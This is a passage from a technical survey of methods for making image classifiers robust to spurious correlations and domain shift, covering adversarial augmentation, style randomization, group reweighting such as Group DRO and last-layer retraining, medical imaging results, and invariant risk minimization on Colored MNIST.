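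The penalty weight γ was a poor guide to the size of the set. Changing it by a factor of ten billion produced no clear trend in accuracy. Perhaps the small number of gradient steps limited the changes before the penalty did.

The second test used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes from three locations in five conditions: dawn, fog, night, spring and winter. The network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree on a class by the area that either assigns to it, then averages over classes. A perfect score is 100. The table averages over the five conditions at each test location:

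| Training scenes | Test location | Ordinary training | Simulated shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, night | New York-like city | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Highway, night | Old European town | 14.5 | 23.0 |
| New York-like city, night | Highway | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| New York-like city, night | Old European town | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| New York-like city, spring | Highway | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| New York-like city, spring | Old European town | 24.6 | 22.2 |

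The method raised the average in every case when networks were trained on night scenes. Volpi and colleagues explained that an ordinary network trained at night is strongly biased towards dark scenery. Brightening an image probably raises such a network's loss sharply, so the search is likely to move towards brighter images, and most of the test scenes are brighter than the training ones. A network trained on spring scenes in the city has no single weakness like this, and the method harmed its performance. The method also improved networks trained on highway scenes in all 50 combinations of training condition, test location and test condition.

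The method did worse in later tests by other groups. Xin and colleagues ran it on four benchmarks, each with several training domains, and it scored 1.3 to 2.6 points below ERM on all four. One of these was NICO, which shows objects in varied contexts. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also reports a lower score for the method on NICO, 66.6% against 73.2% for ERM, although with 5 search steps instead of 15. When the training data come from several domains, they already contain some of the variation that the method has to generate, which may explain part of the difference.

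### One perturbation for a whole domain

Xin and colleagues proposed a different uncertainty set, in which every image from a training domain receives the same perturbation. For each domain e, the attack finds the single change δₑ within the budget ε that most raises the average loss over that domain. The idea is that photos of animals on grass share a background, while the animals differ in shape and position. A perturbation that has to work on all the images should therefore act mainly on the background.

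For small budgets, the difference from ordinary adversarial training is a matter of when to average. If ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the two methods add these penalties to the loss:

one perturbation per image:  ε · E‖∇ₓℓ‖

one perturbation per domain:  ε · ‖E ∇ₓℓ‖

Suppose two images have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The average length is 3.2, but the average gradient is (0, 1), which has length 1. The first component differs between the images and cancels out, while the second is common to both and remains. (Xin and colleagues also showed that the second penalty resembles the one in invariant risk minimization, a method that compares training domains.)

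The cancellation can also hide the bias that the method is supposed to reduce. Adding water behind every bird raises a biased classifier's loss on landbirds and lowers it on waterbirds. In a domain with equal numbers of each, the two effects may cancel, so that training does not penalize the classifier for relying on water.

Xin and colleagues tested background reliance by training on ImageNet-9 images with same-class backgrounds and testing on images with random ones. Their method reached 72.6% accuracy and ERM reached 71.9%, a difference of about 29 images out of 4,185. On NICO, on the mixed image styles of PACS and on wildlife camera photographs, the method beat ERM by 0.1 to 0.5 points. With MNIST as the only training domain, it raised accuracy on USPS from 76.9% to 81.3%. A test set similar to the source therefore need not lose accuracy, and the directions that the uncertainty set covers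 matter as well as its size. But the baseline came from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gain.

Wang and colleagues restricted the perturbations in two other ways. Their first method, MAT, gives each domain a weighted mixture of 5 to 20 perturbations and learns the weights. Their second, LDAT, uses one perturbation per domain, built as the product of two thin matrices, δ = AB, where A has l columns and B has l rows. For a 224 by 224 image with l = 10, this requires 4,480 numbers per colour channel instead of 50,176. The perturbation has a rank of at most 10, which suits repetitive patterns such as grass or snow better than the outline of an animal.

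| Accuracy | ERM | One perturbation per image | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 62.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 61.0% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 74.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| NICO (objects in varied contexts) | 73.2% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Average of the four | 72.9% | 72.7% | 73.9% | 73.3% |

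These small gains probably don't come from simulating new backgrounds. The ℓ2 budget on all four datasets was 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, that changes each pixel value by about a tenth of one brightness level or less. In Xin and colleagues' tests on NICO, larger budgets reduced accuracy, from 72.6% with budgets below 0.1 to at most 67.9% with budgets between 1 and 10.

Wang and colleagues also offered a proof that a lower bound on how much a linear classifier relies on the spurious feature need not keep rising as the spurious correlation gets stronger. The proof requires 2εc₁ + c₂ + ¾ + 1.5ε < 0, where c₁ and c₂ are positive and ε is now half the ratio of the perturbation to the spurious feature. But the condition fails when ε is close to zero, as they describe it, because the left side is then positive.

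A shared perturbation can be much larger if other rules keep it realistic. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) used data from LiDAR, a laser sensor that records a scene as a cloud of points. They learned one small set of deformations for a whole dataset and applied it to the vehicles. Points could move only along the line of sight from the sensor, so nothing hidden came into view, and neighbouring points had to move together. They report substantial improvements on other datasets without fine-tuning. In one example, a detector trained on ordinary German traffic missed an old car and a damaged one, but the version trained with deformations found both.

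### Separate normalization for adversarial images

AdvProp perturbs images in the usual way but changes how the network processes them. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales their internal signals by the mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, so mixing the two distorts the rescaling for both. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) gave adversarial images their own normalization layers and shared all the other weights. After training, the network uses only the normalization layers for clean images.

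Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this raised accuracy on ImageNet. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 and found similar gains:

| Improvement over ordinary training, in points | EfficientNet-B7 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool ordinary classifiers) | 7.0 | – |
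| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | – | 6.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (artificially changed textures) | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The gains on shifted images are several times those on ImageNet, so better general accuracy probably explains only part of them. Most of these test sets change an image's texture, style or quality. None isolates the background, so the results do not show whether AdvProp avoids the increased reliance on backgrounds that Moayeri and colleagues found after ordinary adversarial training.

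### Generated styles and backgrounds

Researchers can specify what should vary and randomise it, instead of searching for the changes that hurt a network most. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, did this with scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They redrew each scene in the styles of paintings from a pool of 10,000, trained on 80% redrawn and 20% original images, and tested on three collections of real street photographs.

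The redrawing works on a network's internal features. If c holds one feature channel of the scene and s the same channel of the painting, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new channel is:

σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

A second network turns the result back into an image that keeps the street's layout but takes its colours and textures from the painting.

With a ResNet-50, the average mIoU on real streets rose from 24.8 to 39.5. Simple random changes to brightness, contrast and colour can achieve much of this gain. In a comparison using a different segmentation design, a ResNet-50 scored 31.5 without augmentation, 37.9 with colour changes alone and 40.7 with the full recipe. A transformer scored 35.1, 36.5 and 40.0 respectively.

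The number of styles mattered more than which paintings they came from. Drawing once from 10,000 styles worked better than drawing three times from 15. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes an earlier method that had to filter out paintings with too little or too much texture, but with 10,000 styles, Eisenhardt and colleagues found almost no difference between simple and complex paintings.

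Styles taken from the real street photographs used for testing worked less well than styles taken from paintings. If the paintings are varied enough, texture and colour stop predicting anything, so the network has to rely on shape and layout. A simulated set can therefore prepare a network for a real shift without containing any image that resembles the new domain, as long as it varies the features that the shift will change.

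Diffusion models, which generate images from text, can vary content as well as style. The same survey describes two methods, DGInStyle and CLOUDS, that add photorealistic generated images to synthetic street scenes. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) automatically cut the object out of each training image and used a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. Their network first learns to give similar features to the same object on different backgrounds, then trains on the labels with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.

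For Waterbirds, each image gets four new versions, two on water and two on land, so the share of birds on a matching background falls from 95% to (0.95 + 2)/5, or 59%. Accuracy on the worst group was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Much of that gain may come from the reweighting, which reached 91.6% without generated images. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the stage that compares backgrounds, generated images and reweighting together reached only 89.6%.

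This approach requires someone to know that the background is the problem, and software that can separate the background from the object. A spurious feature such as image resolution or a hospital's scanner settings would be difficult to separate in this way.

### Choosing the set without the target

All these methods depend on a choice of penalty γ, budget ε, styles or prompts. Researchers would ideally check that choice against the new domain, but they can't when the domain is unseen. Volpi and colleagues tried to avoid choosing γ by training seven networks with different values and using whichever was most confident about each test image. This improved the results on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN but not on USPS, where an adaptation method that could train on unlabelled target images did clearly better.

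Prompts can also bring knowledge of the test domain into training. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs of each of 345 kinds of object and used a diffusion model to generate more images in other styles, with prompts that named the test domain's style, such as sketch or painting. Accuracy improved in the new styles, but the gain was limited for quick line drawings, probably because the diffusion model renders them poorly. The classifier's training data included no real images from the test domains, but the diffusion model's may well have included sketches and paintings from the web.

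In a stricter test, Yadav and colleagues trained a network to tell foxes from wolves and kept the test settings, autumn and dim light, out of the prompts. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% with ERM to 87.4%, but the validation set consisted of 115 images from those same two settings. Another method, retraining only the network's final layer, reached 87.3% without generated images.

Results on Colored MNIST show how much validation data from the target domain can matter. In two of the dataset's domains, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does. In the third, the relationship between colour and label is reversed. Wang and colleagues reported that MAT raised accuracy in the reversed domain from 28.1% to 65.4%, and Xin and colleagues' shared perturbation raised it from 30.0% to 47.5%. Both groups chose their settings using data from the test domain. When Xin and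 colleagues used only the training domains to choose settings, accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 10.0% for ERM and the 10% expected from a model that uses only colour.

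## Giving more weight to under-represented groups

A biased training set often contains some examples that contradict the bias. In Waterbirds, for instance, 5% of the training images show birds on mismatched backgrounds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can score well while misclassifying most of these images. Reweighting methods give such examples more weight in the loss. These methods need no simulated images, but most need someone to label the spurious feature.

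### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) divides the training examples into groups, here by label and spurious feature, and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst. Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019) had proposed it for changes in the mix of labels or data sources. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* adapted it to classifiers large enough to memorise their training data. The objective is:

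minimize over θ:  max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. Training only on the worst group at each moment can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a weight q_g that changes gradually:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
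3. Update the network by gradient descent on the example, with the step multiplied by q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, with η = 0.1. After one update to each group's weight, the harder group has a weight of 0.52. If the losses stayed the same, its weight would reach 0.88 after 20 such updates. In practice, the harder group's loss falls during training, which slows the shift in weight.

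This objective fails if the network can memorise the training set. Once every training loss is close to zero, so is the largest, and Group DRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on the Waterbirds test set:

| Training | Ordinary loss | Group DRO |
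|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A network that cannot fit every example will get some wrong. Errors on rare groups add least to the ordinary loss, so accuracy on those groups collapses, whereas Group DRO makes those errors determine the loss. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, both methods scored 41.1% under standard settings, and Group DRO reached 86.7% with the strong penalty.

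Models still generalised worse on small groups than on large ones. With the strong penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy fell between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group (56 training images) and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

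### Simple rebalancing

A simpler method is to draw from every group equally often, or to discard examples until the groups are the same size. In Waterbirds, this reduces the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 95% to 50%, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

Rebalancing gives every group the same weight, even if one is much harder to learn than another. Sagawa and colleagues found that it was only a little worse than Group DRO on images, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% versus 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% versus 88.9% on CelebA. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI (also called MNLI), rebalancing reached only 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%).

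If the loss is convex, some choice of fixed weights can match Group DRO. But finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem, and they may not exist for neural networks.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that rebalancing classes or groups matched the best methods of the time, while being faster to train and having no additional settings to tune. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

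The groups may not need to be exactly equal in size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, both Gaussian and equally easy to separate. With balanced training data, its average accuracy over the four groups was 92.1%. They calculated the same average for more than 100,000 training mixes, and about a tenth of these reached at least 91.8%.

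That average can hide a larger loss in the worst group. By Pan and colleagues' formula, if the spurious feature matches the label in 64% of each class's training examples, the average over groups falls by only 0.3 points, but worst-group accuracy falls from 92.1% to 89.8%. They also derived which group to collect more of to raise the average fastest. The best choice does not always make the groups more balanced, which is useful when rare examples are expensive.

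### Methods that need fewer group labels

Just Train Twice does not need group labels for the training set. It treats the errors of an ordinary model as a substitute for the minority groups:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop before it memorises the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model with each of those examples repeated many times.

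On Waterbirds, the misclassified images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but this group made up only 19.1% of the errors (about 49 of 260 images). *Just Train Twice* reports two experiments that help explain why such a rough selection works. In one, swapping each misclassified image for a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy, from 86.7% to 86%, so only the mix of groups seems to matter.

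In the other experiment, the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the set of errors, and worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The background is a correct cue for those birds, so part of the method's benefit comes from compensating for a shortage of waterbirds (only 23% of the training images) rather than from countering the background bias.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, corrects a model after ordinary training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The method freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the final layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Delzer and Bender explain that this assumes ordinary training has already produced features for both the bird and the background, and that the final layer merely gives the background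 too much weight.

The balanced set should preferably consist of images that the network has not trained on. The smallest group limits the set's size. For example, the Waterbirds training data has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set drawn from it can contain at most 224 images.

The table combines Waterbirds results from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, by Jo, Kim and Chae, with those of Sagawa and colleagues. Average accuracy here weights each group by its share of the training set.

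| Method | Group labels for training | Average / worst group, Jo and colleagues | Average / worst group, Sagawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.3% / 62.6% | 97.0% / 63.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 89.3% / 83.8% | – |
| Rebalancing | Yes | – | 95.1% / 88.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 97.0% / 90.2% | – |
| Group DRO | Yes | 92.7% / 90.6% | 93.5% / 91.4% |

All four methods greatly reduce the harm from the background, but the smaller differences between them are less reliable. Just Train Twice, for instance, scored 86.7% on the worst group in its own paper and 83.8% here.

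Even methods that train without group labels usually need them for validation. Choosing Just Train Twice's settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both reduced accuracies were below those of an ordinary model chosen by worst-group accuracy (72.6% and 47.2%).

Few labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

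### What a low worst-group loss guarantees

Suppose a new domain contains the same groups as the training data in different proportions q_g, and the examples within each group come from the same distribution as before. The proportions are never negative and add up to 1, so:

loss in the new domain = Σ q_g L_g ≤ (max over g of L_g) · Σ q_g = max over g of L_g

Accuracy in the new domain is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy. The two are equal if the new domain consists entirely of the worst group.

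*Just Train Twice* compares group DRO with an ordinary model. Group DRO's accuracy was at least 91.4% in every group, so it is at least that high for any mix of them. The ordinary model was right about 99% of the time on matching backgrounds and 73% on mismatched ones. If the share of waterbirds stays the same, its accuracy drops below 91.4% once more than about 28% of birds are on mismatched backgrounds. On the training mix, where only 5% are mismatched, the ordinary model is more accurate, at 97.3% compared with 93.5% for group DRO.

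The guarantee therefore covers any change in how a labelled spurious feature relates to the label, which is a correlation shift. It does not cover new kinds of input. Suppose a fraction π of the new domain consists of drawings, on which the model has an average loss of L_new. Then:

loss in the new domain ≤ (1 − π) · (max over g of L_g) + π · L_new

Training on photographs places no limit on L_new. If drawings make up 20% of the domain and the model misclassifies all of them, a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on the photographs guarantees only 73% accuracy overall.

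The guarantee also depends on how people defined the groups. For example, a model might classify sharp photographs of waterbirds on land with 95% accuracy and blurred ones with 50% accuracy. If 10% of the group's photographs are blurred and the rest are sharp, the model's accuracy on the group is 90.5%. In a domain with only blurred photographs, it would be 50%, even if the proportions of the four labelled groups stayed the same.

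Treating each hospital as a group does not solve this problem. The guarantee would then cover every mix of patients from those hospitals, but patients from a new hospital with a different scanner are not such a mix. Finally, L_g is the true average loss in a group, and a low loss on 56 training images is weak evidence about it, as the 15.4-point drop in the smallest group shows.

### Allowing for changes within groups

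Jo, Kim and Chae extended Group DRO in October 2025 with a hierarchical uncertainty set. The group proportions can change freely, as before, and the examples within each group can also change by a limited amount. If z(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer for an input x, the new objective is:

minimize over θ:  max over q of Σ q_g · E_g[ max over z′ of ℓ(z′, y) ], with ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g

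At each step, the algorithm changes an example's features to raise the loss, bringing them back within ε_g if necessary. It then updates the group weights and the network as in Group DRO. Volpi and colleagues also measured distance in the network's features, but penalised it instead of imposing a fixed limit on each example.

The limit on how much a group g can change is ε_g = ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in the group, so smaller groups can change more. In Waterbirds, this limit is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land.

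To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed what the smallest group contained. For the coloured digits, they rotated its test images by 90 degrees. For Waterbirds, they trained on waterfowl over land and tested on seabirds over land. For CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, changed | Hierarchical, original | Hierarchical, changed |
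|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

(The original Waterbirds figures use corrected labels, because three species had the wrong ones.)

Adding glasses, which are not part of the group definition, lowered Group DRO's performance on CelebA by almost 30 points. Last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3%, while the hierarchical method, which models changes within a group, lost 18 points. Modelling these changes clearly helped but did not remove the problem.

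The extended guarantee holds only if the features of the new examples stay within ε_g of those of training examples from the same group, and nobody can check this for an unseen domain. The formula also allows little change in large groups, although a new camera would affect every group. All three tests used images from the original collections, so they show better robustness to changes within a group but not transfer to a new data source.

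### Scarce data and inferred groups

Delzer and Bender tested reweighting under much harder conditions in April 2026. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the most biased versions, the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time, so each minority group had eight training and two validation images. The test sets were much larger, except in one small medical dataset that they used in its original form.

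They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on each of nine versions of five datasets, then tried to correct it with Group DRO, last-layer retraining or one of three methods based on explaining the network's decisions:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction but penalises the network for responding to it.
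- **CFKD** alters images until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy. SpRAy produces a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the network, then clusters similar heatmaps. The table averages their results. "Group average" is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

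| Method | Group average, nine datasets, true labels | Worst group, nine datasets, true labels | Group average, five datasets, true labels | Group average, five datasets, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 64.7% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
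| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1% | 63.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine datasets. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. This gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

Delzer and Bender put the reweighting methods at a disadvantage by retraining the last layer on images from the original training set instead of new ones, and by applying Group DRO to a network that had already finished ordinary training. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The exception was the small medical dataset, which had 93 images per group and an initial accuracy of 81.6% on the balanced set. Last-layer retraining raised its group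 average from 72.5% to 82.7%. The poor overall ranking is therefore evidence only about reweighting with very small minority groups.

Inferring the groups was often impossible. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Even on one of those five, where the spurious feature was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to mark the clusters by hand. They doubted that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have found the same clusters.

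The tiny validation sets also made it hard to compare models reliably. With two validation images from a minority group, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average across groups by 12.5 points. A model that is right half the time will classify both images correctly in a quarter of cases. If a search tries 20 such models with independent errors, there is over a 99% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A model that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of the two images in 19% of cases.

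With inferred labels on the watermark dataset, the version of RR-ClArC with the best validation score had a group average of 57.0% on the test set. The version ranked twelfth on validation would have done about as well as the best one chosen with true labels, which scored 68.7%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have fewer settings to search over, so the search is less likely to pick a model that scored well on validation by chance.

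### Tests on medical images

One of Delzer and Bender's two medical datasets came from Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides. They used slides from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts, and made the colour a strong clue to whether the tissue contained cancer. In the more biased version, the uncorrected network had an average accuracy across groups of 55.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 9.2%. Group DRO raised these to 72.6% and 53.9%, and RR-ClArC to 81.3% and 68.7%.

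The methods ranked differently on the less biased version. Last-layer retraining had the highest group average, at 81.8%, while CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes expert knowledge.

The other medical dataset shows ovarian follicles. The task is to tell whether a follicle has started growing, and the spurious feature is its size. CFKD reached a group average of 83.9% and last-layer retraining reached 82.7%, but the difference means little because the test set has only about 150 images.

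Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used much larger datasets and combined rebalancing with feature disentanglement. Disentanglement divides a network's features into a part z₁ for diagnosing the disease and a part z₂ for predicting the spurious feature. Training then minimises:

classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

Here D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts, and λ sets how strongly to penalise it. Müller and Berens tried several measures, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. They also tested an adversarial classifier, which works like domain-adversarial training but removes information about the spurious feature instead of the domain.

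One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from Stanford, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, where the spurious feature was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. In both training sets, 95% of images had the usual combination of disease label and spurious feature.

They tested each model on the original test set, on a balanced one with no correlation, and on an inverted one where 95% of images had the combinations that were rare in training. Each score is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so random guessing would score 50.

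| Method | X-rays: original / balanced / inverted | Eye scans: original / balanced / inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Adversarial classifier | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Distance correlation | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
| Mutual information | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
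| Mutual information and rebalancing | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |

Ordinary training looked as good as any other method on the original eye scans, where no image had the filter, but the inverted test showed that it relied on the filter.

Müller and Berens concluded that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. This is clearest on the eye scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the score on the inverted test from 90 to 98. On the X-rays, the one-point difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Mutual information did equally well there without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

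They also checked whether a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the diagnostic features z₁. Its accuracy was 85% after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, compared with 50% by chance. The two corrected models diagnosed the disease almost equally well, so a network can retain information about a spurious feature without relying on it much. This fits the reasoning behind last-layer retraining.

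The benefit depended on how strong the bias was. For the eye scans, the corrections made little difference until about 90% of the training images with the filter also had the disease label. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

These medical experiments show that reweighting and related methods can reduce reliance on a known spurious feature, but none of them tests transfer to a new hospital. The Camelyon17 test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, and only the group proportions changed. The balanced and inverted tests by Müller and Berens also changed only the group proportions, using new patients from the same collections. The follicle test used a held-out part of a single dataset.

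Images from a new hospital can be much harder to classify, as Miller and colleagues found with Camelyon17's unseen hospital. Fairness may not transfer either. A model that is equally accurate for men and women at one hospital could be less accurate for one sex at another hospital, because different equipment or a different mix of cases can change the images within each group by different amounts.

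Hospital data can also be too biased for reweighting. In a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, studied by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee and cited by Müller and Berens, almost all the positive cases came from one source and the negative cases from other hospitals. Models learned to recognise the source from markers and annotations on the images. Group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples from every combination of source and diagnosis, and this collection had almost no examples of some combinations. Correcting for one such cue can also lead a model to rely on another. Choosing training images to avoid these cues improved accuracy on data from elsewhere, even though it left fewer images to train on.

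## Learning features that are stable across training domains

Reweighting usually requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it. When data come from several hospitals or cameras, the source of each example is already known and can be used instead. If a feature predicts the label equally well in every training domain, it may do so in a new one too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. Suppose 80% of the cows from one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those from another. Grass is a strong cue in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it is spurious. ERM pools the photographs, so it cannot use this difference between countries.

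### Colored MNIST

To test the idea, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits:

1. Label each digit 0 if it is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour each digit red or green, so that the colour matches the final label for 80% of digits in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain.

A classifier that identifies every shape correctly is 75% accurate in all three domains, while one that uses only colour averages 85% accuracy in training but scores 10% in the test domain.

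| Accuracy | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Using the two training domains as the groups in Group DRO would not solve the problem, because colour predicts the label better than shape does, even in the domain where colour is less reliable.

### Invariant risk minimization

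Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Let Φ be the feature extractor, w the classifier on top of it, and Rₑ the average loss in domain e:

minimize over Φ and w:  Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ),  where w minimises Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every e

On Colored MNIST, the best colour-based classifier assigns its predicted label a probability of 80% in the first domain and 90% in the second. The predicted labels are the same in both domains, but the probabilities differ, so no single colour-based classifier is optimal in both. A shape-based classifier should assign 75% in both domains, so shape satisfies the condition that one classifier be optimal in both.

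Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain at every step. In practice, Φ outputs a single score (the log-odds of the label), and a gradient penalty replaces the condition:

minimize over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. If the derivative is not zero, scaling every score up or down would lower the loss in that domain, so the model is overconfident or underconfident there.

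If a classifier always has confidence c and a score of size s, and is right a fraction p of the time, the derivative of its log loss is s(c − p). A colour classifier fitted to the pooled data has c = 0.85 and s = 1.73. Its derivatives are 0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.015. The shape classifier has zero penalty, but its loss over the two domains is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour classifier. The shape classifier therefore has the lower total of loss plus λ times the penalty only if λ is above about 19.

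### Failures of the gradient penalty

The penalty tests only whether scaling all the scores by the same factor would help, so a model can pass by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a version of Colored MNIST in which the input is two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one example, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other.

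The table gives the mean squared error for this example, with labels of +1 and −1 and a penalty strong enough to force both derivatives to zero. In the unseen domain, colour matches the label 10% of the time.

| Squared error | Training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| IRM with the gradient penalty | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 |

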